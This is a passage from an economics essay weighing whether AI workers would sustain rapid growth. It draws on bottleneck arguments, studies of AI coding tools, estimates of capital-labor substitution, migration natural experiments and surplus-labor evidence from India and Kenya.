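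Cowen argues that when AI speeds up some steps, the steps it does not speed up become more important. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for new drugs, the number of new drugs depends on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. Staff who hate AI, organizations that are slow to adopt it and energy shortages would have similar effects. In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen guessed that government, health care, education and non-profit organizations make up about half of the US economy. He expects them to use AI poorly without quickly going out of business. Their share of the economy also grows as the rest becomes more efficient, which is the Baumol effect.

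Cowen also appeals to the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He says the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team, and wherever AI is good, the worst performer will soon be a human. Michael Kremer's original 1993 model is milder, because it multiplies the quality of every step. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 90 percent of the time, the whole job goes right 35 percent of the time. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, the figure rises to 90 percent. That is a large gain, but better AI then adds nothing until it takes over the last step.

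Cowen also argues that adding intelligence to the economy would not raise productivity dramatically, because people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. But that wage gap measures what an employer gains by hiring one cleverer person in place of another. Forecasts of growth from AI workers rest mainly on having more workers, and a modest return to IQ does not reduce the gain from adding them. Cowen's argument has more force against the idea that superhuman intelligence would make each AI worker worth many people. Even there, wages may understate the effect of intelligence, since an inventor's employer captures only part of the invention's value to its users.

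Patel said that costs rise in barbershops because labor is scarce and barbers could leave for better-paid work. He argued that costs would stop rising for this reason if AI could put a thousand times as many workers into every barbershop and technology company. Cowen replied that other inputs would become scarce instead, and that extra intelligence would lose value as it became plentiful. Patel said AI systems could also supply conscientiousness and patience with regulators. Cowen agreed but still expected half a point. He gave the example of clean water, which much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce.

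Much of this exchange depends on what AI will be unable to do. More AI workers help if the bottleneck is writing a better application to the regulator, but they help much less if it is a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Neither speaker had evidence about how much of the economy is limited by steps like the trial.

They also disagreed about the effect of population, which matters more for growth models. Patel asked what would happen if the world's labor force doubled overnight, and Cowen was not sure that the growth rate would noticeably change. Semi-endogenous models agree with Cowen about lasting growth, since they tie it to how fast the number of researchers grows, not to how many there are. But output would still jump, by about half in the production function even without new machines. Cowen thinks the effect of population is lopsided, so that losing nine tenths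 of the world's people would wreck the economy while adding people would not enlarge it in proportion. The production function has no such asymmetry, since with machines fixed, a tenth of the workers make a quarter of the output and ten times the workers make four times as much. Cowen's view therefore depends on some further cause, such as institutions that decay when people leave but cannot absorb many newcomers, and Cowen gives little evidence for one beyond examples.

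### What happened when programmers got AI workers

Programming is a good test of the human-bottleneck argument, because AI has advanced further there than in most work and software firms keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes that developers submit for checking before the changes are added to the main program.

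Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI accounts for only part of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46. The added pull requests were larger than before and leaned toward new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

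People then had to check all this code. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The bottleneck Cowen describes had appeared within a year. The company got around it mostly by having AI review code too. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Many of the remaining human reviews became approvals without a comment. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, which suggests that the quality of the code held up, though that is a coarse measure. He and colleagues could not measure the value of the added code.

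This was a favorable site, with unlimited AI budgets and managers who wanted the tools to succeed. Even so, adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, and the second estimate is statistically uncertain. Spending per developer on the main AI tool, Claude Code, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Part of the increase in spending reflects developers switching from another tool whose cost the figures omit, but the gap also looks like steeply diminishing returns to AI labor when the number of people stays the same.

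Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from lines of code to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work unattended. The table shows the rise in each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adopting tools from the first two generations.

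| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 10% | 20% |

With all three generations of tools combined, commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Unattended agents cannot publish releases, so the 30 percent comes from the other tools. It is also the least certain estimate, because releases rose by 29 percent for Claude Code but by close to zero for the two other agents in the same category, and because releases lag behind the code that goes into them.

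Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 best matches the autocomplete results, which means AI output and human effort are strong complements. They treat the number as suggestive, since it comes from one tool and a very stylized model. In the model, if AI wrote an unlimited amount of code and people did everything else as before, releases would rise by only about 9 percent. The agents in the table raised releases by 20 percent, most likely because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests.

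That makes the result less damaging to growth models than the low elasticity suggests. Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI takes over most or all of the steps, and in both studies the gains grew as AI took on more of them. But the result is a serious problem for forecasts that assume AI's present abilities, because weak links keep most of the extra code from becoming finished software.

Another obstacle was a lack of customers. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase since the middle of 2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor or people need time to discover them, and we can't tell which from the data. The AI workers who helped write those apps were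 not idle, but much of what they made went almost unused, and a count of idle workers would not include this waste.

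## Is labor or capital the scarcer input?

People can also be idle because there are too few machines for them to work with. Capital would then be the bottleneck, and AI workers would lack machines too. Eckaus (1955) made the classic case for this in *The factor proportions problem in underdeveloped areas*, arguing that modern industry offers little choice about how many workers run each machine. A country with few machines and many people therefore cannot employ everyone, however low a wage they would accept. The surplus workers crowd into activities such as farming, where proportions are more flexible, and add little there. This is the strongest theoretical form of the objection from idle workers, because it explains why more labor of any kind, human or artificial, would not raise output.

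### One worker per machine

In the small economy described earlier, a machine costs one unit of output, people invest a fifth of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If every machine needs exactly one worker and each pair makes one unit a year, then 100 machines and 120 workers produce 100 units a year, and 20 people are idle. Adding another worker, whether a person or an AI that does the same job, would not raise output. Lower pay would not get the idle people hired, because no employer has a spare machine.

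With investment, people build 20 machines in the first year and lose 10, which leaves 110. A year later they have 121, enough to employ everyone. From then on labor is the scarce input, and output stays at 120 until the workforce grows or methods improve. Investment therefore ends a shortage of machines unless the workforce grows as fast as people can add machines, which here is 10 percent a year.

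Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, gives the general form of this condition. Ignoring depreciation, capital permanently limits growth only if the saving rate times output per unit of capital is lower than the growth rate of effective labor (the number of workers times their productivity). In rich countries, effective labor grows by perhaps 2 or 3 percent a year, and investment has kept pace.

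The effect of AI on the rigid economy depends on whether it replaces only the worker or both the worker and the machine. Software that drives a truck replaces the driver but still needs a truck. While 20 people are waiting for machines, such software adds nothing to output. Once there are enough machines for everyone, the software lets growth continue because it can operate the new machines. But even if the software is free, output grows only as fast as people add machines, at 10 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent a year, they would have to invest two fifths of their output instead of one fifth.

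A system that drafts contracts, by contrast, needs little besides the chips it runs on. Installing 50 such machines, each making one unit a year, raises output from 100 to 150 at once and leaves the 20 idle people idle. If the new machines cost one unit each but make three units a year, growth approaches 50 percent a year. People idle for lack of machines are therefore evidence against the value of more truck-driving software, but not against the value of machines that need no worker.

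### The elasticity of substitution

Real production is more flexible than this. A builder can dig a trench with one excavator and one driver or with twenty people and shovels. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ. It is the percentage increase in machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to machine costs and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5.

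The standard formula with a constant σ is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter a is the weight on capital. When σ is 0, inputs combine in fixed proportions, as in the rigid economy. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which with a = 0.4 is the production function used so far. Machines and workers are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

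The next table shows output after a change in one input, starting from 100 machines and 100 workers making 100 units, with a = 0.4.

| σ | Machines doubled | Unlimited machines | Workers doubled | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 118 | 124 | 132 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 167 | 143 | 250 |
| 1 | 132 | no limit | 152 | no limit |
| 1.25 | 133 | no limit | 153 | no limit |

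If σ is below 1, adding only labor or only capital can raise output only up to a limit. This strengthens the growth models' premise, because no amount of investment in ordinary machines can raise output past the limit set by a fixed workforce. Trammell and Korinek write that when machines and workers are complements and the labor supply grows slowly, "labor is the primary bottleneck to output". But adding AI workers without new machines also has a limit. If σ is 0.3, even an infinite number of them would raise output by less than half.

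The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, σ, hardly matters for small changes. Employing nearly all idle Americans would increase labor by 8 percent and raise output by 4.6 percent if σ is 0.3 and 4.7 percent if it is 1. But σ matters a lot for the changes in the AI forecasts. With machines fixed, a year of 30 percent growth requires 55 percent more labor if σ is 1, 63 percent more if it is 0.5, and 85 percent more if it is 0.3. If σ is 0.3, no number of workers could produce a second such year.

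If the elasticity is above 1, accumulating machines can in principle sustain growth without more people or better methods. But a value only slightly above 1 does not help much in practice. With σ at 1.25, the output added by each new machine in the small economy falls toward 0.01 units a year, well below the 0.1 units each machine loses to wear.

### How large is it?

Measuring σ is hard because wages, machines and technology change together. When firms use more machines per worker as wages rise, part of the change is substitution, and part may come from new methods that would have favored machines at any wage. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, cite a 1978 proof that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time cannot separate the two. Researchers have to assume something about technology or find wage differences unrelated to it, and their results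 depend on the choice. A 1976 study that assumed technology favored neither input estimated σ at 1 for the United States, and later work that relaxed the assumption found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman published the best-known high estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, 1.25, in 2014. They compared countries where the price of investment goods fell at different rates. If they are right, cheaper machines displace workers on balance, which would explain why labor's share of income has fallen in many countries.

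Oberfield and Raval used US census data to compare manufacturing plants in places with higher and lower wages. Because productive plants might themselves push up local wages, they relied on wage differences that came from other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. They found that σ was between 0.3 and 0.5 within a plant and between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The second range is higher because when wages rise, plants that use many machines gain a cost advantage, and customers shift to them from plants that use many people.

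In Oberfield and Raval's simplest model, the two effects combine as σ(total) = (1 − χ) × σ(plant) + χ × ε, where ε measures how readily customers switch between products and χ, between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their use of machines. With illustrative values of 0.4 for the plant elasticity, 0.1 for χ and 2 for ε, the total is 0.56, and about a third of it comes from customers switching. Their actual estimates also attribute about a third to switching. This weakens the fixed-proportions argument, since an economy can change its mix of labor and capital even if none of its factories can. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955, the year of Eckaus's article, that plants with fixed proportions can together behave like an economy with σ equal to 1.

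Most surveys of the literature put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, below 1. *σ: The Long and Short of It* (Chirinko, 2008) concludes that the evidence points to a range of 0.4 to 0.6. *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2014) filters short-run swings out of US industry data, because firms take years to change their equipment, and estimates a σ of about 0.4. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach et al., 2020) combines earlier estimates into a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole US economy. Epoch AI's automation model, described in *GATE* (2025), takes its substitution parameter from the middle of that range, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6.

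*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) is the most critical survey. It covers 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. An estimate's size should be unrelated to its margin of error, but less precise studies tended to report larger elasticities. That pattern appears when researchers keep searching until they get a positive and statistically significant result. Correcting for it lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and that use data on the cost of capital as well as wages, lowers it further to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. Unlike the first correction, this second step depends on judgments about the best method, which Gechert and colleagues acknowledge are subjective. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate relies on comparisons between countries, which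 Gechert and colleagues identify as a source of upward bias.

All this favors a σ between 0.3 and 0.7 for capital as a whole, but it is much less clear that AI resembles the rest of capital. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, argues that the economy-wide σ lumps together too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI. For example, it covers warehouses and lathes as well as chatbots, even though a warehouse does not do a worker's job.

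Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separated the kinds of capital using data from European countries. Computers, communications equipment, software and patents, taken together, were substitutes for labor, with an elasticity above 1, while buildings and traditional machinery were complements. The overall elasticity was below 1 but rose over time. This result is fragile, because in Jerbashian's 2024 draft the overall elasticity was above 1 and declined after 2008. The split between computing and traditional capital is the same in both versions, and it puts AI in the group that substitutes for labor.

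The estimates also hold technology fixed, whereas automation changes what machines can do. Oberfield and Raval find that changes in technology that favored machines lowered labor's share of income in US manufacturing by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010. Cheaper or more plentiful machines cannot explain the decline, because with σ below 1 they would have raised labor's share. Historically, then, labor's share has fallen mainly when machines became able to do new things, and AI is a change of that sort. A σ of 0.5 estimated from existing kinds of capital, such as forklifts and office buildings, is therefore a poor guide to AI's effects.

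A single elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) may be too simple. Dimitrije Ruzic finds that machines per worker respond 30 to 80 percent more strongly to the price of labor than to the price of capital, because firms also replace workers with inputs they buy from other companies. A subscription to an AI service is one such input.

### What the labor share reveals

The labor exponent of 0.6 comes from the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive. In the nine European countries Jerbashian studied, this share was 68 percent in 1996 and 66 percent in 2020. Economists take these figures as evidence that labor is scarce at the margin, meaning that one more worker would add substantially to output.

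This reading assumes that competition between employers keeps wages equal to the marginal product. A firm that pays less loses the worker to a rival, and a firm that pays more loses money. If workers were as abundant as in the rigid economy with 120 workers and 100 machines, competition for jobs would push the wage to zero, or to whatever people can get without a job, and the labor share would collapse. In the CES formula with σ at 0.3, doubling the workforce without adding machines cuts the labor share from 60 to 23 percent.

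Rigid wages weaken this reading because an economy where another worker would add nothing can have the same labor share as one where more workers would raise output. Suppose a law in the rigid economy sets the wage at 0.6 units. Employers hire 100 people, pay them 60 units and keep 40, so the labor share is 60 percent, although another worker would add nothing. In an economy with the same labor share and σ equal to 1, 20 percent more workers would raise output by nearly 12 percent.

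Other evidence weighs against explaining the labor share by rigid wages and fixed proportions. Trammell and Korinek note that the labor share in industrialized countries stayed roughly constant for well over a century from the mid-1800s, while output per person rose many times over. For rigid wages to keep the share constant, laws and unions in very different countries would all have had to raise pay in step with productivity. The plants Oberfield and Raval studied also used different mixes of people and machines where local wages differed, which plants with truly fixed proportions could not do.

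Employers' power over wages has the opposite effect, making the labor share understate labor's output elasticity. A hospital that is the only large employer of nurses in a town can pay them less than the value they add, because they have few other places to work. If employers in general paid 80 percent of the marginal product, a 60 percent labor share would imply an output elasticity of 0.75. Prices well above cost have a similar effect, since some of the apparent return to capital is then profit from those high prices. *The Elasticity of Aggregate Output with Respect to Capital and Labor* (Vollrath 2024) allows for such markups and puts the output elasticity of capital in the United States between 0.24 and 0.37 for 1996 to 2018. If the two elasticities add up to one, labor's is between 0.63 and 0.76, so an exponent of 0.6 is, if anything, slightly low.

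Trammell and Korinek's models assume that everyone has a job. They call this assumption harmless for an economy like the United States' over the past century, where unemployment fluctuated around a low and fairly steady rate, but warn that it may not hold if AI makes wages fall sharply. The labor share is some evidence of what an additional worker is worth now, but it would be weaker evidence of what one would be worth in an economy that already had many AI workers.

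### When many workers arrive at once

The weak-response version of the objection holds that extra workers add little where labor is plentiful. Sudden migrations come close to testing this directly. If machines are fixed and all workers are alike, the CES formula predicts that 8 percent growth in the workforce will lower wages by about 3 percent if σ is 1, 6 percent if it is 0.5, and 10 percent if it is 0.3. If wages do not fall, machines or methods must have adjusted, or the newcomers must have complemented the existing workers.

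The most disputed case is the Mariel boatlift. On 20 April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 crossed to Florida by October, most of them within six weeks, and more than half settled in Miami. They went there because of family ties, not a booming economy, so local economic strength cannot explain both the inflow and any change in wages. In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, Card (1989) estimated that the migrants raised Miami's labor force by 7 percent. Card compared Miami with four other cities, including Atlanta and Houston, and found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of non-Cuban workers between 1979 and 1985.

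Borjas, in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, objected that Card had looked at the wrong workers. About 60 percent of the arrivals had not finished high school, so the number of dropouts in Miami rose by 18 percent, more than twice as fast as the workforce. Borjas found that dropouts' wages fell by 10 to 30 percent, which implies that each 1 percent increase in their number lowered their pay by 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

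But Borjas's sample consisted of non-Hispanic male high school dropouts aged 25 to 59, and the survey interviewed only about 20 of them in Miami in a typical year. Peri and Yasenov (2017), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, used a larger survey and broader groups of workers. They compared Miami with the weighted mix of 43 other cities that best matched its wages and workforce before 1980, rather than with hand-picked cities. Neither wages nor unemployment among high school dropouts differed significantly through 1983, and in most samples the wage estimate was slightly positive. They calculate that in Borjas's data, chance alone could produce wage gaps of 15 or even 20 percent.

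Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt also noted that the share of black men among the low-skilled workers surveyed in Miami rose in the same years, which could have lowered the measured average wage without anyone's pay falling. Borjas (2017) disputed this in a reply. On balance, the evidence favors a small effect, mainly because Peri and Yasenov's data are better. But none of it is precise enough to rule out the 3 percent fall that the ordinary production function predicts. In any case, a fall in dropouts' wages would be as much evidence about how well dropouts can replace high school graduates as about machines.

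Part of the reason the effect is small may be that newcomers compete mostly with each other. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor* (2026), which pools estimates from several countries, reports an average that corresponds to an elasticity of about 13. This makes immigrants and natives close but imperfect substitutes, so a 10 percent rise in the number of immigrants relative to natives lowers immigrants' relative pay by about 0.75 percent.

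*How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (Lewis 2008) examined two other explanations, that Miami expanded industries that employ many low-skilled people and that its firms were slower to adopt technology that replaces them. The evidence favored slower adoption, so abundant labor held back automation in Miami, as the Effective Altruism Forum post discussed earlier conjectured about India.

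A much larger inflow reached Israel after the Soviet Union lifted its limits on emigration. Friedberg (2001), in *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*, reports that immigration increased the country's population by 12 percent between 1990 and 1994. Native wages grew much more slowly in occupations that took in more immigrants, but immigrants may have ended up in occupations that were already doing badly. Friedberg corrected for this by using immigrants' previous jobs in the Soviet Union, which predict their occupations in Israel but cannot have responded to Israeli wages. With that correction, the apparent harm to native workers disappeared.

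Israel also provides evidence on capital. Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, found that capital per worker stayed almost constant through the inflow when they weighted immigrants by productivity. Immigrants' productivity was low at first because many took jobs below their training, and it rose as they learned the language and found better work. If the capital stock had not responded, a workforce 12 percent larger would have produced about 4 percent less per worker.

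The largest of these inflows came after the Second World War, when about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe settled in West Germany and raised its population by almost a fifth. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters, 2022) compares counties that received many of them with counties that received few. The authorities had settled people largely where housing had survived, not where there were jobs. Counties with more expellees developed more manufacturing and had higher income per person decades later. The paper's model, in which more people produce more ideas, implies that the expellees raised income per person in the whole country by about 12 percent after 25 years. On that estimate, output grew more than in proportion to the number of people. But the effect took a generation, and investment was unusually high because West Germany was rebuilding, so the result is hard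 to apply to other settings.

### When workers leave

The United States did the opposite in 1964. To raise the pay of American farm workers, the government ended the bracero program, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts, removing almost half a million seasonal workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. They found no sign that the exclusion raised farm wages or the employment of American workers.

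Farms had adjusted in other ways, such as buying machines where they already existed. Mechanical harvesters picked almost none of California's processing tomatoes in the early 1960s and nearly all of them by the end of the decade. Farms tended to plant less of some crops that people still had to pick by hand. So labor limited production of those crops, but it stopped limiting tomato production within about five years.

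Farms lost a large part of their workforce when the braceros left and did not have to pay more to replace it, but they replaced it mostly with capital. Growth forecasts expect the same substitution from AI, though here it happened one harvester and one crop at a time. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for the objection than for the claim that firms leave labor-saving machines unused while labor is cheap. Farms could adopt the harvester because it was ready when the workers left, which also suggests that a large drop in available labor can reveal a higher σ than small wage changes do.

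### How fast machines would have to follow AI workers

None of these episodes supports the claim that extra workers add little to output in an economy that can invest, but they don't test it at the speed the AI forecasts require. Israel's inflow was about 3 percent of the population a year, and capital kept up. With fixed technology, explosive growth requires machines and workers to both grow by 30 percent a year. In Jerbashian's nine European countries, the capital stock averaged 3.6 times annual output, so expanding it by 30 percent would take more than a full year's output.

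Cheap AI workers would relax this constraint, because employers could add many more of them to existing equipment and get more out of each machine. How much more depends on σ. In the CES table, 100 machines with unlimited workers make at most 250 units if σ is 0.5 and 148 if it is 0.3. Suppose those ceilings apply to an economy whose capital is now worth 3.6 years of output. If AI workers are free and unlimited, so that all investment goes into machines, and people still invest a fifth of output, then output grows by about 14 percent a year if σ is 0.5 and 8 percent if it is 0.3. Wear on traditional capital, at Jerbashian's rate of 3.6 percent a year, lowers those growth rates to about 10 and 5 percent. To reach 30 percent after wear, people would have to invest about half of output in the first case and about four fifths in the second.

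Those figures are far above any growth rate a rich country has sustained, but far below explosive growth. The result differs sharply from that of Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, in which a fifth of output was enough. The main reason is that their formula sets σ equal to 1, which puts no ceiling on what a given stock of machines can produce. The calculation here leaves out better methods, which would raise the ceiling.

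Another limit is how quickly firms can absorb new equipment. *GATE* uses a one-year timescale for capital to adjust, with a range from half a year to two years, but the studies behind that choice give values from 0.1 to 10. A one-year timescale would barely slow an expansion like Israel's, but it would matter a great deal in an economy that tried to double its factories in under three years.

The calculation also assumes that every AI worker needs the same surroundings as a person, such as an office, a vehicle or a place on a production line. A system that drafts contracts needs almost no capital beyond its chips, and their cost is already counted in the cost of the AI worker. But software that drives trucks can't be put to work until someone builds the trucks, and before that the steel mills and assembly plants needed to make them. The more of an economy's work is like drafting contracts,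 the less the stock of ordinary capital limits how fast it can grow.

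## Why has plentiful labor not made poor countries grow fast?

Israel and West Germany absorbed large inflows of workers, but both had modern firms and the means to invest. Most of the world's underused workers live in countries that have had surplus labor for decades and still grown slowly. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with labor-bottleneck models, because it suggests that extra labor raises output only a little.

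### An economy with people to spare

The development economist W. Arthur Lewis proposed the classic model of poor countries with plentiful labor in 1954. He divided a poor economy into two sectors (Gollin 2014, *The Lewis Model*). In the "capitalist" sector, firms equip workers with machines. The "subsistence" sector consists of family farmers, porters, street traders and others who get by on little. In the model, firms can hire as many subsistence workers as they want for slightly more than those workers earn now, so wages stay flat while firms expand.

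In the small economy described earlier, growth stopped because the workforce was fixed at 100. If those 100 workers are instead the modern sector of a larger country, where 900 more people do subsistence work that adds 0.2 units each, every new machine gets a worker and returns to investment don't diminish. The modern sector then grows by 10 percent a year, which is the fifth of output that people invest minus the tenth of the machines that wears out. National output grows more slowly, by about 3 percent in the first year and 8 percent in the 24th, because the modern sector starts small. After 24 years all 900 people have moved to the modern sector, so wages start to rise and growth slows. Economists call this the Lewis turning point.

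In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, as in Lewis's, labor keeps pace with machines, so investment alone sustains growth. The main difference is that Lewis's villages eventually run out of spare workers, while people can keep buying AI workers. Countries with surplus labor are therefore the closest historical test of what happens when labor stops being scarce.

In Lewis's model, a country with plenty of workers can also stagnate. If the modern firms in the example invested only a tenth of their output, they would just replace worn-out machines, and growth would be zero however many people were waiting for jobs. Lewis thought the central problem of development was how a country that saves 4 or 5 percent of its income comes to save 12 to 15 percent.

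Gollin is skeptical of this emphasis on capital. If poor countries lacked only machines, foreign investors should have supplied them. Under the production function, a new machine earns four times the return in a country with the same methods and a tenth as many machines per worker. Gollin considers it an unsolved puzzle that capital does not move in to employ the surplus workers. Poor countries probably lack something besides machines, making investment there less profitable than the production function implies.

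### Would anyone miss the farm workers?

Lewis described the marginal product of labor in overpopulated countries as "negligible, zero, or even negative". But economists who survey households and farms nearly always find that extra work produces something, and Gollin notes that this usually holds even for children and the elderly.

In 1968 Lewis replied that an hour of farm work is not worthless, but that in India or Egypt perhaps a tenth of unskilled workers outside the capitalist sector could still leave without reducing output much. Both claims can be true if the remaining workers are willing to work longer. Suppose five relatives each work six hours a day on the family plot. If everyone works an hour less, the harvest shrinks. If one of them leaves for a factory, the other four can work seven and a half hours each and bring in the same harvest.

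Street trading is similar. Another popcorn seller at a busy corner earns money mostly by taking customers from the other sellers, so the work helps the seller's family but adds almost nothing to the country's output.

Few studies have measured how many people could leave farming. Gollin cites a 2010 calculation by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig that about 20 percent of India's farm workers are surplus. But they attribute the surplus to farms being inefficiently small, so these workers remain useful where they are until the farms are consolidated.

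### Villages with too few jobs

Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, tested for surplus labor by hiring workers away from their villages' casual labor markets. Between 2014 and 2018, they recruited men from 60 villages in Odisha, in eastern India, for factory jobs within commuting distance that lasted two to four weeks. In 30 villages, they hired an average of 24 percent of the men who did casual labor, choosing at random among those who signed up. In each of the other 30, they hired one to five men.

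The test is what happens to wages and employment among the men who stay behind. Suppose 100 men want work at the going wage and there are 60 jobs. If 24 men leave, the other 76 compete for the same 60 jobs, so employers have no trouble hiring and each remaining man is more likely to find work. If there had been 100 jobs, employers would be 24 men short, so they would raise wages and fill fewer jobs.

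Both patterns appeared, at different times of the year. In the busier months, village wages rose by 5 percent within about a week, and local employment fell by 22 percent. In the lean months, neither wages nor total local employment changed, but the share of remaining men with paid work rose by 38 percent, from about 14 percent to nearly 20. This is close to what a shortage of jobs predicts, since each man's chances should rise by 32 percent if 24 percent fewer men compete for the same number of jobs.

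Breza and colleagues conclude that at least a quarter of the male labor supply could not get paid work in the lean months. Much of this idleness was hidden because the men worked for themselves when nobody would hire them. When factory jobs became available, self-employment among the men who had signed up fell by 24 percent, and small landholders cut work on their own farms by 64 percent. Unemployment as official surveys measure it did not change.

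One cause is that village wages rise more easily than they fall. *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets* (Kaur 2019) used rainfall in 600 Indian districts to track changes in the demand for farm labor. Wages rose in good years and did not fall back afterward, nor did they fall in droughts. This rigidity reduced employment by 9 percent.

The Odisha experiment supports Lewis's reply of 1968, but only for part of the year. The experiment also does not show that the men produced nothing, since small farmers who took factory jobs did less work on their own land. Breza and colleagues left out August and December, the months of peak planting and harvest, to avoid disrupting farm work. If a man moved away for good, the village would probably lack his labor in those months. A robot that did a field hand's work would add almost nothing to such a village in a lean month but could be valuable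 at harvest.

### Shops with too few customers

Poor countries also have people who have jobs but spend much of the day waiting for customers. An experiment in western Kenya tested what happens when they get more customers. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money and varied how many villages in each area did. In the treated villages, transfers during the peak twelve months equaled more than 15 percent of a year's output.

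In a standard model, the money multiplies as people spend it. Egger and colleagues estimate that recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. If the people who earned that 76 cents also spent 76 percent of it locally, they would add another 58 cents, and so on. These rounds of spending add up to 0.76 / (1 − 0.76), or about $3.20 for each dollar received. But output rises by that much only if local producers can supply the goods. If they are already working at full capacity, the extra money just raises prices.

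Prices rose by 0.1 percent on average. Business revenue rose by 65 percent in villages that received cash and by 48 percent in nearby villages that did not. Households that received nothing were spending 13 percent more a year and a half after the transfers began. Egger and colleagues estimated that the multiplier, the rise in local output per dollar transferred, was about 2.5. The standard error was about 1.4, so they could not firmly rule out a multiplier below 1.

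Egger and colleagues found that inputs hardly changed, with no clear increase in hours worked, firms' investment in equipment, or the number of firms. They speculate that this was because many businesses had slack. The average non-farm business saw fewer than two customers an hour, and a miller who is already at the mill can grind more maize without working longer.

Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024, *Slack and Economic Development*) looked for that slack by surveying 5,380 non-farm businesses in the same county and in four large Nairobi markets. At some businesses, interviewers stayed nearby for an hour after the survey and discreetly noted whether the people there were doing anything productive.

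| | Rural homesteads | Villages | Rural markets | Nairobi markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed time spent on productive work | 39% | 48% | 62% | 85% |
| Firms that could make 10% more at no extra cost | 31% | 29% | 40% | 3% |
| Capacity in use, as firms report it | 60% | 61% | 63% | 63% |

Walker and colleagues attribute this slack to the fact that a business cannot hire half a person or buy half a machine. A tailor with four hours of sewing a day still has to spend the whole day at the market, because walking back to the farm would use up the remaining time. The smallest mill on sale may grind more maize than the village eats. The problem is worst for tiny firms, because a second worker doubles a firm's capacity while a 51st adds 2 percent. About 90 percent of the rural businesses had no employees. Because each owner is making a sensible choice, there is no pressure for the slack to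 disappear, as there is after a recession.

Observed work time is the most convincing of these measures. Reported capacity use is nearly the same in villages and in Nairobi, although Nairobi traders were far busier, so it probably reflects more than idle labor. That weakens the comparison with the United States, where manufacturers report using about 80 percent of capacity. Even if the reported figures are accurate, raising capacity use from 61 to 80 percent would produce a one-time output gain of 31 percent. That would be large for a poor country but close little of the gap with rich ones.

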